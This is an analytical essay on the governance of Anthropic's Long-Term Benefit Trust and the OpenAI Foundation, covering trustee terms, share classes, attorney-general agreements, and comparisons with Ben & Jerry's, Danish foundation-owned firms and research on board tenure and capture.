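Anyone can order a copy of a Delaware company's charter, but the Trust did not have to file its agreement anywhere. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, also from 2024, AI Lab Watch objected that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. Outsiders knew that trustees served one-year terms, but because the agreement was secret, they did not know who could shorten or lengthen those terms.

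The blog also warned that the right of the company and long-standing stockholders to enforce the Trust might be a simple way to subvert it. The right is less worrying than it sounds, because somebody has to be able to enforce a purpose trust, and enforcing an agreement is different from changing it. If a trustee sold a vote on a board appointment, stockholders could ask a court to step in, but if the trustees appointed a director who wanted slower product launches, stockholders would have no case unless the choice broke the agreement.

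Giving stockholders the enforcement right is still a problem because they are more likely to sue trustees for neglecting the company's finances than for neglecting humanity, whose benefit is the Trust's purpose. The blog later tentatively accepted both the enforcement right and the charter's thresholds as reasonable, but kept asking Anthropic to publish the agreement.

Anthropic made the trust agreement public on October 26, 2026. Rijo lists it as Exhibit 99.1 to the prospectus and the founders' agreement as Exhibit 99.2, alongside five charter and bylaw documents. Critics' objection that outsiders could not read the trust agreement no longer applies, but it was valid for the three years in which Anthropic presented the Trust as a safeguard.

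The listing also makes future changes harder to hide. American securities rules generally require a listed company to report a charter or bylaw amendment within four business days. OpenAI is not listed, and its two-thirds rule for firing the chief executive was not public for about seven months. However, Anthropic's trust agreement is not part of its charter or bylaws, so prompt disclosure of a change to it would depend on other rules, such as those on changes to shareholders' rights.

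### What employees vote on

Anthropic gives Class E shares to its employees, except the co-founders. The shares have no economic value and, according to Anthropic's prospectus, carry votes "only on certain limited matters," which Popular AI describes as specified protections in the company's structure. Employees therefore do not vote in ordinary elections of directors, and Anthropic does not need their approval for its budget or its next model. An employee who goes to work for a rival loses the shares.

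The clearest example is the protected seat, one of the Trust's four. If the board's nominating committee rejects the trustees' choice for that seat, employees decide, so the trustees do not have sole control over it.

### Whether founders and employees can overrule the Trust

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote, but Popular AI points out that the Trust's power to choose directors lies outside that vote. Combining votes is therefore not enough, so Mowshowitz's conclusion must depend on some specific action that founders and employees can take together.

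They can at least obstruct the Trust in filling the protected seat. Suppose the seat is vacant and the trustees nominate a critic of the chief executive. The nominating committee, on which Daniela Amodei sits, refuses, and the employees side with the committee. The Trust then has three directors and the founders can fill the other three seats, so neither side has a majority. If the chief executive's tie-breaking vote still applies after the listing, Dario Amodei and the other two directors chosen by the founders could outvote the Trust's three.

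This would effectively overrule the Trust without amending anything, but it requires a vacant seat, a cooperative committee, an employee majority and a tie-breaking rule that still applies. If someone already holds the protected seat, that director has the deciding vote, and the founders and employees can only prevent the trustees from choosing a replacement, not nominate one themselves.

Abolishing the Trust's power is harder. Under section 242 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, the board must first approve a charter amendment. That normally takes four of seven directors, so the three whom the founders choose would need the support of one of the Trust's appointees. The amendment then needs a majority of the general vote, which the Class F share provides by itself. Finally, the holders of a class of stock vote separately on any amendment that would harm that class's special rights. The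 Trust holds the only Class T share, so the trustees could block the amendment regardless of how employees voted.

A broader override would therefore have to come from a special rule, such as a clause in the trust agreement that obliges the trustees to accept changes approved by both founders and employees. It would be a natural successor to the old failsafe and would explain why Mowshowitz mentions the two groups together. The strength of the override would depend mainly on how many employee votes it required. If employees held 10,000 Class E votes and cast 6,000 of them, a majority of votes cast would be 3,001. Two-thirds of all Class E votes would be 6,667, more than the 6,000 cast. Under either threshold, the founders' approval might require only four people.

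Such a rule would shift power away from investors. Under the old thresholds, the founders needed the support of either the preferred stockholders or nearly everyone with a vote. Employees know far more about the company than most investors, but they work for managers whom the Trust is supposed to help oversee. At OpenAI in 2023, almost the whole staff sided with the chief executive against the board within three days. Employees could also refuse to help the founders abandon the commitments that drew many people to the company.

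The founders may also be able to protect the chief executive without any employees. By default, holders of a majority of the voting stock can amend a Delaware company's bylaws. Unless Anthropic's charter rules it out, four founders could use the Class F vote to adopt a bylaw like OpenAI's, so that dismissing the chief executive would take the votes of six of seven directors. The Trust's four appointees would then be two votes short. A court might strike down a bylaw whose obvious purpose was to defeat the Trust, but the trustees would have to find a way to bring the case.

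### If the Class T share passes to someone else or ends

Anthropic has planned for the Class T share leaving the Trust or disappearing. According to KSL, the company wrote that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." Even if the share passed to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on its public benefit purpose.

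This safeguard is modest because the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit is weak. The new holder could appoint a majority of the directors, and presumably dismiss any who resisted, without owning any economic stake in Anthropic.

The new holder could not easily remove the public benefit purpose. Its four directors could approve a charter amendment, but the amendment would also need a majority of the general vote. While the Class F share exists, the founders can block it. Once that share lapses, the holder would need a majority of the Class A votes, so the safeguard would depend on scattered public shareholders.

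If the Class T share ended, all seven directors would be elected by the general vote under the ordinary rules. While the founders still had their 50.1%, they could choose the entire board, and Anthropic would resemble Meta with several founders instead of one. If the founders' special share had also ended, the Class A shareholders would choose every director, though staggered three-year terms would slow them down. The founders would therefore gain four seats if the Trust ended before their own share did, which is a good reason not to let them end the Trust alone.

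Before the listing, the Trust also had some warning of deals that might weaken it. loops reports that Anthropic had to notify the Trust before transferring a majority of the shares or a sufficiently capable model. According to AI Lab Watch, the 2024 charter gave the trustees five days' notice of a transfer of at least half of the voting power. That was perhaps enough time to stop a deal if the trustees already had a majority of the board, but probably not if they first had to fill a vacant seat.

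### Changes that need the OpenAI Foundation's consent

At OpenAI, Group cannot act on certain matters without the Foundation's written approval. These matters are listed in the agreement that the California Attorney General signed with OpenAI in October 2025. The agreement also requires the Foundation to notify California at least 21 days before it consents to certain changes.

| Change at OpenAI Group | Does the Foundation have to approve? | Does California get 21 days' notice? |
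|---|---|---|
| Sale of the company or of material assets | Yes | If control changes |
| New mission in the charter | Yes | Yes |
| Charter amendment ending the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors | Yes | Yes |
| More Class N stock | Yes | Not listed |
| New stock that votes on directors | Yes, with an exception for some Class B stock, such as in acquisitions | Only if a charter amendment materially reduces Class N rights |
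| New corporate governance guidelines | Yes | Not listed |
| Bylaw that harms the Foundation disproportionately as Class N holder | Yes | Not listed |

Ordinary rules on directors' terms are less protected than the Foundation's right to appoint them. A bylaw giving Group's directors three-year terms would need approval only if it disproportionately harmed the Foundation as the holder of Class N stock, or if the governance guidelines also had to change. If the Foundation could still remove directors at any time, Group could argue that longer terms did no harm.

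The rule on firing the chief executive raises the same difficulty. If Group's board increased the threshold from two-thirds of its non-employee directors to all of them, the Foundation would still appoint every director, but its appointees would find it much harder to dismiss Sam Altman. Whether this counts as disproportionate harm to the Foundation is debatable. The change would not require 21 days' notice in any case, because that duty covers amendments to the charter, not the bylaws.

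The Foundation keeps all of its approval rights only while it holds the Class N stock, and its own board decides whether to give the stock up. The votes of six of its eleven directors would presumably be enough, and nine of the eleven also sit on Group's board. The agreement does not list giving up the stock among the decisions that require notice, but doing so would probably count as a change of control, which does require notice. The directors would also have to show that the decision served the Foundation's mission. Anthropic's trustees had less freedom before the listing, because they could convert their stock only if a supermajority of other stockholders agreed.

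The agreement contains no rules on how long the Foundation's own directors serve. They can apparently lengthen their terms or add seats without giving California 21 days' notice. The Foundation's directors, who sit at the top of OpenAI's chain of control, thus have more freedom to change their own terms than to change the terms of the directors of the company below them.

### What the attorneys general secured

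California's agreement requires only a majority of Group's directors to be independent, but every member of the audit, compensation and nominating committees must be. Altman therefore cannot join the nominating committee, whereas Anthropic put its president on its equivalent committee.

OpenAI promised that the chair of the safety committee would not sit on Group's board, and that within a year "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair would also serve only on the nonprofit Foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board about a month before the deadline. His appointment fulfilled the second promise if "current" meant anyone on the board at the deadline. If it meant a director who was already serving in October 2025, he does not count, and one of the directors on both boards should have left Group's board.

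Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide annual training for directors who serve on both boards, so a company employee helps train the people who oversee the company. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior managers must be available every quarter.

The 21 days' notice gives California time to react but no veto. The notice must include all the material facts, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed. The attorney general can hire experts to study a proposal and charge the Foundation for reasonable costs. If OpenAI went ahead despite the state's objection, the state would have to sue, and the agreement sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

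Only California's attorney general and the OpenAI Foundation are parties to the agreement, so nothing in it gives employees, donors or members of the public a right to enforce it. It has no expiry date, and neither party can end it alone, but they can end it together in writing without asking a court. Californians elect their attorney general, and a future one could release OpenAI from its promises or never sue to enforce them.

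Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reached similar terms on the Foundation's control, its safety committee and the overlap between the boards. She also secured advance notice of significant corporate governance changes. That wording is broader than California's list and might cover changes to the Foundation's own rules. Delaware can also go to court, because its attorney general supervises charities incorporated there. That authority does not depend on the 2025 conditions and would outlast them.

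A stock market listing would be the first serious test of these arrangements, because OpenAI would probably have to rewrite Group's charter and investors might ask for a vote on directors. The Foundation could refuse, but if it agreed to a change that materially reduced its Class N rights, California would get three weeks' notice first.

### Who outside each body can correct it

If a majority of Anthropic's trustees began selling board appointments, Anthropic or stockholders who qualified under the trust agreement could take them to court. If a majority of the OpenAI Foundation's directors did the same, either attorney general could sue them. Stockholders have more money at stake and closer contact with the company, but they may not object if the buyer of a seat promises higher profits. An attorney general owns no shares, but knows mainly what OpenAI reports and has many other charities to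 supervise.

If both bodies obeyed the law but became complacent and kept reappointing weak directors, a lawsuit would probably fail. At Anthropic, the founders and employees might be able to intervene if Mowshowitz is right. At OpenAI, Group's shareholders could use their limited power to remove its directors, but nobody outside could vote out the Foundation's board.

If board members became complacent and agreed too readily with managers, Anthropic's founders would be poorly placed to correct them, because several founders are the managers. Shareholders at either company might be content as long as the stock rose. The attorneys general could still intervene at OpenAI, but they would have to prove that directors had betrayed the mission and not merely trusted Altman's judgment. Anthropic was never a charity and has no comparable agreement with a public official.

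## Whether the terms limit entrenchment

Short terms should prevent entrenchment if members must regularly seek renewal, those who decide on renewal are willing to refuse poor performers, and the replacements differ from the people who leave. All three conditions are plausible on a board that shareholders elect. On a self-electing body, the members are also the voters, and a rule can guarantee only the first condition.

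### Renewal by colleagues

Anthropic's trustees come up for renewal every year. The OpenAI Foundation has published no term length for its directors, so they may never face a renewal vote.

Trustees have one advantage in judging poor performance, because they see one another work, while most shareholders know a director only from a paragraph in a proxy statement. But trustees also depend on one another's votes for renewal. Suppose one of five trustees has stopped reading the company's safety reports. A colleague who wants to drop this trustee needs two allies. If the attempt fails, the colleague comes up for renewal within a year, and the aggrieved trustee has a vote. If nobody tries, all five keep their seats. Shareholders who vote against a director don't run this risk, since directors have no say over who owns shares.

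Poor performance by a trustee is also hard to demonstrate. Shareholders can point to falling profits, but no annual figure measures humanity's long-term benefit, and a trustee who always defers to managers can describe this as patience. No trustee is known to have lost a renewal vote, but the Trust has held too few of these votes for that to mean much.

The Trust's replacement trustees include an economist and an astrophysicist, whereas their predecessors included an AI safety researcher. But a faction can still entrench itself by recruiting people from any profession who will vote with it. New trustees also answer to the other trustees, as their predecessors did.

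One-year terms are therefore a much greater risk to individual trustees than to a majority. They can even help a majority entrench itself by letting it drop dissenters quickly.

The argument for short terms works better when one group elects another.

| Body | Who decides on renewal | Reason to expect refusals | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trustees | The trustees | They see one another's work | Each will need the others' votes |
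| The Trust's four directors | The trustees, with wider approval for one seat | The trustees do not owe their seats to the directors | The trustees work part-time and depend on the company for information |
| Anthropic's other three directors | Mainly the founders | The founders have billions of dollars at stake | The Amodeis help decide on their own seats |
| OpenAI Foundation's directors | The same directors | They see one another's work | They may have no fixed terms |
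| OpenAI Group's directors | The Foundation | Two attorneys general are watching | Nine of the eleven voters hold the seats in question |

The Trust's own directors are the best case for the argument, because the people who judge them hold no seats on the same board.

### Fried and Reiter's objection

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) object to self-election itself, so a shorter term would not satisfy them. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions of dollars from investors who want profit, then let self-appointed people decide how much of that profit to give up for the sake of humanity. They call these people guardians and describe them as "agents without principals" who answer only to themselves.

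A company that installs guardians must believe that it should partly serve society, that directors chosen by investors will not make it do so, and that guardians can represent society. Fried and Reiter doubt that guardians can represent society. A company can tie a manager's pay to profit, but it cannot pay a guardian for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure the benefit. Most critics conclude that guardians will do too little, giving way to investors, founders and employees who own stock. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much. In the worst case, which they call "double trouble", guardians harm investors and also set back their own mission.

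They find only three companies that have ever combined outside investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They think the first two ended in double trouble, and that Anthropic may have avoided it because the failsafe made its trustees wary of provoking investors. They wrote in May 2026, before the listing. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus suggests that founders and employees have since taken over the investors' role. If so, the trustees now have to worry about provoking them instead.

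Two failures among three companies is thin evidence, and OpenAI is not a clear example. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors fired Sam Altman at least partly over safety, but the WilmerHale review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust. They answer that the motive does not matter, because investors nearly lost everything and Altman remained CEO in the end. But if the directors acted because they thought Altman had misled them, an ordinary board might have done the same. Fried also discloses serving as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

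An obvious reply is that the Trust is meant to protect the trustees from investors. Anthropic created it because ordinary directors have many reasons to favor shareholders. If investors could replace the trustees whenever their decisions cost too much money, the trustees would serve little purpose. Fried and Reiter concede much of this. They accept that guardians who cost investors money while advancing the mission would be working as intended, and that a failsafe makes guardians more likely to do too little.

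This reply does not explain why the trustees should answer to nobody else. A company can keep investors from choosing the trustees without letting the trustees choose themselves. For example, a court or a group of universities could fill the seats. Such appointers might know little about AI, and someone would have to choose them too, but they would not need the trustees' votes to keep their positions.

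### One-year terms at Ben & Jerry's

For 25 years, Ben & Jerry's had almost the same arrangement as the Trust. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an eleven-seat board, with nine seats for independent directors who elected their own successors by majority vote. The merger agreement gave these directors one-year terms, with no limit on how many they could serve. Unilever could remove one of them only if a majority of the independent directors asked for it in writing.

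Ben & Jerry's directors had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever controlled finances and operations and appointed the chief executive. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief for the ousted directors and the foundation, quotes a Unilever lawyer as saying of the board's permanence, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

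For two decades the directors and Unilever kept their disputes private. The directors say they stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008. Fried and Reiter report that the directors also considered suing at times.

Anuradha Mittal, who runs the Oakland Institute, a policy nonprofit, served on Ben & Jerry's board for about seventeen years in one-year terms. She joined in 2007, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry's ousts board chair Mittal as it sets new term limits* (2025), and became chair in 2018. Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry’s Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026) gives 2008 as the year she joined.

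In July 2021 the company announced it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and would not renew its Israeli licensee's license. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever stock. Unilever's market value soon fell by almost $10 billion, but it had also just published disappointing results, so the board's decision explains only part of the fall. In June 2022, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank. This is the double trouble Fried and Reiter have in mind, because the directors had cost Unilever's investors money and the sales they wanted to stop could now continue forever.

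The directors sued Unilever in July 2022 and settled in December. Unilever agreed, among other things, to give $5 million to human rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to its approval. Unilever then rejected her first choices, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked donations and censored their statements on Gaza.

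Mittal kept her seat for three and a half years after the permanent sale. If her colleagues followed their own rules, they renewed her one-year term at least three times in that period. Annual renewal gave them regular chances to replace her but no reason to do so, and they may have thought she was right and blamed Unilever for the outcome.

### The nine-year limit

Unilever split off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. According to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's brief, Magnum had told investors that the split would not change how Ben & Jerry's was governed. On December 15, about a week after the split, Ben & Jerry's announced a nine-year limit on board service, which it said followed Magnum's own model and best practice. It also required directors to comply with Magnum's code of business integrity.

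The limit covered years already served. FoodNavigator's *Ben and Jerry’s removes three board members following introduction of new rules* (2025) reports that Mittal had to leave at once, and Daryn Dodson and Jennifer Henderson at the end of the year. Three other independent directors refused to sign the code, which the brief alleges would have given Magnum control over their personal phones. Magnum also blocked the independent directors' new choice for a seat, Chris Miller, a former head of Ben & Jerry's social mission. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), six of the board's eight members had gone by late January. The two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever.

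The merger agreement still barred the owner from removing independent directors on its own initiative. Magnum says it removed nobody but changed the conditions for holding a seat, which the sitting directors no longer met. The directors argue that disqualifying them counts as removal because it has the same effect, and that a company can't use its bylaws to cancel a promise in a contract.

No court has settled the point. The ousted directors added it to their existing lawsuit, which the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity funded by the company, joined in March 2026. *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026) reports that Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth on August 21. He held that the merger agreement gave the directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal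 of directors, but they may still challenge the new eligibility rules.

Five days later the company announced three new directors for the independent board. Co-founder Ben Cohen told Wells-Spackman that the company had added them improperly (*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement.

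Mittal is now suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation. Magnum has accused her of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" behavior as chair, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). The Ben & Jerry's Foundation plans to close by the end of 2026 because Magnum cut its funding.

### Ending entrenchment or removing a check

Magnum can make a reasonable case that the limit ended entrenchment. Mittal had been on the board for about seventeen years, and only colleagues appointed through the same process could remove her. Nine years is a common benchmark, and Britain's corporate governance code treats longer service as a reason to question a director's independence. A spokesperson told Fortune (*They ain't got no soul*, 2026) that Magnum had not dismantled the board, and that the three directors who refused to sign the code had made themselves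 ineligible.

The case that Magnum removed a check rests on how and when it acted. Within days of becoming the parent company, it imposed the limit on directors who were suing Unilever, its former owner, and counted their past service toward it. The brief alleges that in February 2024 Peter ter Kulve, now Magnum's chief executive, told the head of Ben & Jerry's, "You need to fix your board," and threatened to get rid of the directors. The directors also say that most of those Magnum removed had served less than nine years. That seems to be true only if Miller is counted, since the limit applied to three of the other six.

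The choice of successors is the strongest evidence against Magnum's account. Magnum blocked the remaining independent directors' nominee, and the company then picked new directors itself. If Magnum had wanted only to end long service, it could have imposed the limit and let the remaining independent directors fill the empty seats.

Still, leaving the choice to the remaining directors would probably have kept the same politics on the board. Miller had worked at Ben & Jerry's for seventeen years and had led its social mission, so anyone who thought that one faction had taken over the board would have seen little improvement. Magnum, the owner, could have broken up the faction by choosing the successors, but then it would have chosen the people meant to check it. Only an outside appointer could have ended the faction's control without giving Magnum control of the board.

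At Anthropic, too, a nine-year limit adopted by the Trust today would affect nobody until September 2032, when Neil Buddy Shah completes nine years. A three-year limit that counted past service would remove Shah immediately and nobody else. Either rule might sound like a routine reform, so outsiders would need to know who had proposed it and who would choose the next trustee.

Fried and Reiter reject the conclusion that Magnum's success shows the directors had been accountable to the owner all along, because the legality of the change is in dispute and everyone involved, including Unilever, behaved for more than four years as if the directors could not be removed. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article published before the limit, identified the opposite danger, that a company like Ben & Jerry's is exposed to an unchecked parent with different aims. The directors had secure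 seats as long as the owner respected their contract, and now they may be unable to enforce most of it.

### What long service does to a board

The best-known study of director tenure offers some support for a limit of about nine years. In *Zombie Board* (2018), the accounting researchers Sterling Huang and Gilles Hilary compared American companies by the average tenure of their outside directors. Company value and profitability rose with tenure and then fell, as did the quality of acquisitions, financial reporting and executive pay decisions. An earlier version of the research put the peak at about nine years. Huang and Hilary suggest that directors learn on the job for some years, until the harm from entrenchment outweighs the benefits of experience.

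A comparison like this can mislead because troubled companies may replace their directors more often. Huang and Hilary therefore also looked at sudden deaths of outside directors, since companies don't choose when these happen. Share prices tended to rise on the news if the death moved the board's average tenure closer to the apparent optimum, and to fall if it moved the average further away.

The Trust's four trustees had served an average of 16 months by December 2026, far short of the point at which long service starts to hurt. Most of OpenAI's directors had joined in 2024 or later. If the pattern holds for these bodies, inexperience is a bigger problem for them than entrenchment, and a strict term limit would make their inexperience worse.

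The finding about learning probably applies to trustees, because they also need time to understand the company they oversee. The nine-year figure applies less well. Huang and Hilary studied boards that shareholders elect and judged them mainly by financial results, whereas a trustee who does the job well may reduce profits. Knowledge of AI also goes out of date faster than knowledge of most industries.

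### Companies owned by self-electing foundations

Many Danish companies, including Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg, are controlled by foundations whose boards largely choose their own members. Earlier studies found these companies about as profitable as companies with ordinary investors, which suggests that self-election does not reliably lead to complacency.

In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen examined data from 2003 to 2008 on 113 foundation-owned Danish companies. Companies whose managers were more distant from the foundation, for example because different people sat on the two boards, performed better financially than the others. Hansmann and Thomsen think distance makes a foundation's board judge the company more as an outside owner would. The study does not prove that distance caused the better results, because companies with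 good results may also find it easier to keep their foundations at a distance.

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that Danish foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than other companies. The low turnover of managers could reflect patience or entrenchment. The longer survival suggests patience, although a company can survive for decades under mediocre managers.

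The American chocolate maker Hershey is a less flattering example. The self-electing trustees of a charitable trust that supports a school control the company. In 2002 they announced a plan to sell their controlling stake, but dropped the plan after Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), estimated that the announcement raised the share price by more than 25% beyond what market movements explained, and that the cancellation lowered it by 11.8%. Some of the rise reflected the premium that buyers pay for control. But investors apparently thought the company would be worth much more without the trustees, and a public official helped the trustees keep control.

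Fried and Reiter warn against taking reassurance from the examples of Novo Nordisk or Hershey. Both companies' owners need profits to fund research grants or a school, so their interests are similar to other investors' and they can judge their directors by the money that comes in. Anthropic's Trust receives no dividends and has no comparable measure of success. The OpenAI Foundation is closer to the Danish model because it owns a large stake in OpenAI Group, but its mission can require it to give up profit.

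Hansmann and Thomsen's result counts against OpenAI's structure, because the Foundation's board overlaps heavily with the company board it is supposed to judge. Anthropic's trustees keep more distance from the company. Danish foundation boards, however, answer to a state regulator that can remove their members. Anthropic has no equivalent, and OpenAI's closest is the attorneys general.

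## Whether the terms limit capture

Frequent turnover makes it harder for a faction to keep control of a board, but it can make capture easier. Each departure gives managers, investors or a government another chance to influence who comes next. Newcomers know less than the people they supervise, and members who expect to leave soon have reason to think about their next job. So one-year terms alone do little to protect Anthropic's trustees from capture. It helps more that managers and investors have no vote on renewing the trustees, and that the trustees hold no stock in the company while they serve.

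### Managers and founders

Anthropic's trustees must consult the chief executive and the directors about each new trustee, so high turnover gives managers frequent opportunities to comment. The trustees have made four appointments since 2023, about one every ten months. Managers can influence the choice without a veto. If candidates look equally good and the chief executive clearly prefers one, the trustees have little reason to pick another. Several choices like that could change the Trust's character without anyone giving in to pressure.

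New trustees also depend more on the company for information. Someone in their first months cannot know which questions managers avoided the year before. The same is true of the board's safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The Trust chose both, but neither had been a director for a year or made a career in AI.

The rules are most effective at stopping managers from using renewal as a threat. A trustee who displeases Dario Amodei needs only the other trustees' votes to stay, and most of the Trust's directors need only the trustees' support. Managers may get to object before each renewal, but they do not vote on it.

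Renewal is not the only thing a trustee may hope for, however. Managers can also offer a job.

### Cuéllar's move to Anthropic

On August 4, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was hiring one of its trustees, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, as its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and government relations. He had been on the Trust for less than seven months. He reports to Daniela Amodei, according to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, Reuters). She had publicly welcomed him to the Trust in January, and she is one of the directors the trustees must consult about his successor.

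Anthropic said that Cuéllar "has stepped down from the Trust to join the company" and that the Trust would choose a successor under its normal process. The announcement did not say when he resigned or when the job was first discussed. It also did not mention a waiting period or say whether he had recused himself from decisions in which he had a personal interest. Any wait must have been short, because he had already joined the company when the article *Artificial Intelligence* appeared on the website Social Science Space later in August.

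The timing matters because the trustees announced Ben Bernanke's appointment on July 9, 26 days before Anthropic announced Cuéllar's new job. Cuéllar had one of only three votes before Bernanke joined. If he was already discussing the job, he had a conflict of interest when he helped choose another of the company's overseers, but not if the talks began in mid-July. Recusal would have been awkward in any case, since it would have left the choice to two people.

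The move has an innocent explanation. Anthropic needed someone who could deal with governments. Dastin reports that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses, and that the Trump administration had temporarily barred the company from selling its most powerful models to foreigners. Cuéllar had served in three presidential administrations and co-led a study that informed California's 2025 law on AI developers. He had also started his planned job at Stanford in July, a few weeks before the move, which he probably would not have done if he had spent months seeking a job at Anthropic. As an executive, he may also help managers understand what worries the trustees.

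Even if Cuéllar did nothing wrong, every later trustee knows that Anthropic may hire trustees as senior executives. A trustee who hopes for such a job has an interest in being liked by managers and, because technology companies usually pay executives partly in stock, a less direct interest in the share price. Anthropic's prospectus describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", but the published rule covers only what they own while in office. Even without a job offer, a trustee might ask gentler questions of people who could become colleagues.

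One such hire among five departures is too few to show a pattern. It contrasts with Jason Matheny's exit over a possible conflict of interest, or perhaps only the appearance of one, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Stock exchange rules are also one-sided. Nasdaq does not treat a director as independent until three years after the director last worked for the company, but an independent director can take a job at the company at any time. Fidji Simo moved from OpenAI's board into its management in 2025.

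### Directors who join under a sitting chief executive

Turnover helps a chief executive most when the chief executive also influences who replaces departing directors. Suppose a fraction *d* of directors leaves each year, regardless of who appointed them, and the chief executive picks every successor. After *t* years, the chief executive will have chosen a fraction 1 − (1 − *d*)^*t* of the board.

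| Directors leaving each year | Chief executive's choices after 2 years | After 5 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 57% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 97% | More than 99% |

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) tested whether boards supervise less well when more of their directors joined after the chief executive took office. It called these directors "co-opted" and measured their share of each board. The sample covered companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American companies, from 1996 to 2010. On average, 47% of directors were co-opted. Independent directors made up 69% of the average board, but about half of them had joined under the sitting chief executive.

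Coles and colleagues found that chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs over poor stock returns if more of the board was co-opted. When the co-opted share was one standard deviation above average, at about 79%, the link between returns and dismissal was almost two-thirds weaker than on an average board. When every director was co-opted, the link nearly disappeared. Chief executives with more co-opted boards were also paid more, but their pay was not more closely tied to the company's performance.

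The proportion of independent directors explained little of this. But boards with more independent directors who had joined before the chief executive were quicker to dismiss the chief executive after poor returns, and paid them less.

The measure of dismissal is crude because it counts any chief executive who left before the age of 60 as forced out. A chief executive whom everyone trusts may also get both a secure job and a say over new directors, without one causing the other. To check this, Coles and colleagues used a 2002 rule change, when the stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short had to appoint new ones under the sitting chief executive, which made some boards more co-opted. The earlier findings largely held up when the researchers compared these companies with others.

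Later research supports both a more critical and a more favorable view of co-opted boards. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025) links co-opted directors to more takeover defenses. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* found signs that such boards encourage innovation, because managers who worry less about losing their jobs take more risks. At an AI company, a secure chief executive can more easily delay a profitable model for safety reasons or release a dangerous one.

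OpenAI fits the study's pattern closely. Sam Altman became chief executive in 2019, and all of OpenAI Group's nine directors except Altman and Adam D'Angelo joined the nonprofit's board or Group's after that. Those seven make up 78% of the board, about one standard deviation above the study's average. The measure may overstate Altman's influence, since employees had asked for Bret Taylor by name in 2023 and Altman was not on the board when Taylor joined. But most of the board that made Altman harder to dismiss in October 2025 had also joined after he became chief executive.

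The measure is of little use at Anthropic because Dario Amodei has run the company since its founding in 2021, so nearly any director joined after he took charge and counts as co-opted. A more useful test is whether he helped choose them. The trustees elect the directors for the Trust's four seats, so he does not choose those directors directly. At an ordinary company, the chief executive at least approves the candidates, who then almost always win. Amodei cannot veto the trustees' candidates, although the protected seat is a partial exception.

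Managers still have an indirect link to the directors, because they comment on the choice of the trustees who choose the directors. Turnover has probably weakened this link so far, because only one of the trustees Anthropic itself picked is still serving.

The directors who did best in the study had joined the board before the chief executive took office. The Trust cannot yet provide such directors. If Amodei left, the Trust's directors would help choose his successor and would then fit that description, so the trustees would have good reason to keep them on for several years.

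### OpenAI's shared directors

At OpenAI, managers have less need to influence the foundation from outside, because most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Critics in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) doubt that such a foundation can act independently. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of more than 60 organizations that monitors the restructuring, asked whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk." Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation contrasted it with the foundations that came out of California's health insurance conversions in the 1990s, each of which was governed separately from the company its money came from.

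OpenAI replies that the close connection helps the charity. Taylor has argued that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation's stake is worth and the more it can give away. This is a fair answer to the worry that the Foundation will lack money, but it does not address whether the Foundation would ever restrain the company, and it gives the directors a respectable reason not to. Even a director with no personal stake could hesitate over a safety decision that took $50 billion off the company's value, because the Foundation, which owns 26%, would lose $13 billion. That is more than half of the $25 billion the Foundation has pledged to health, curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

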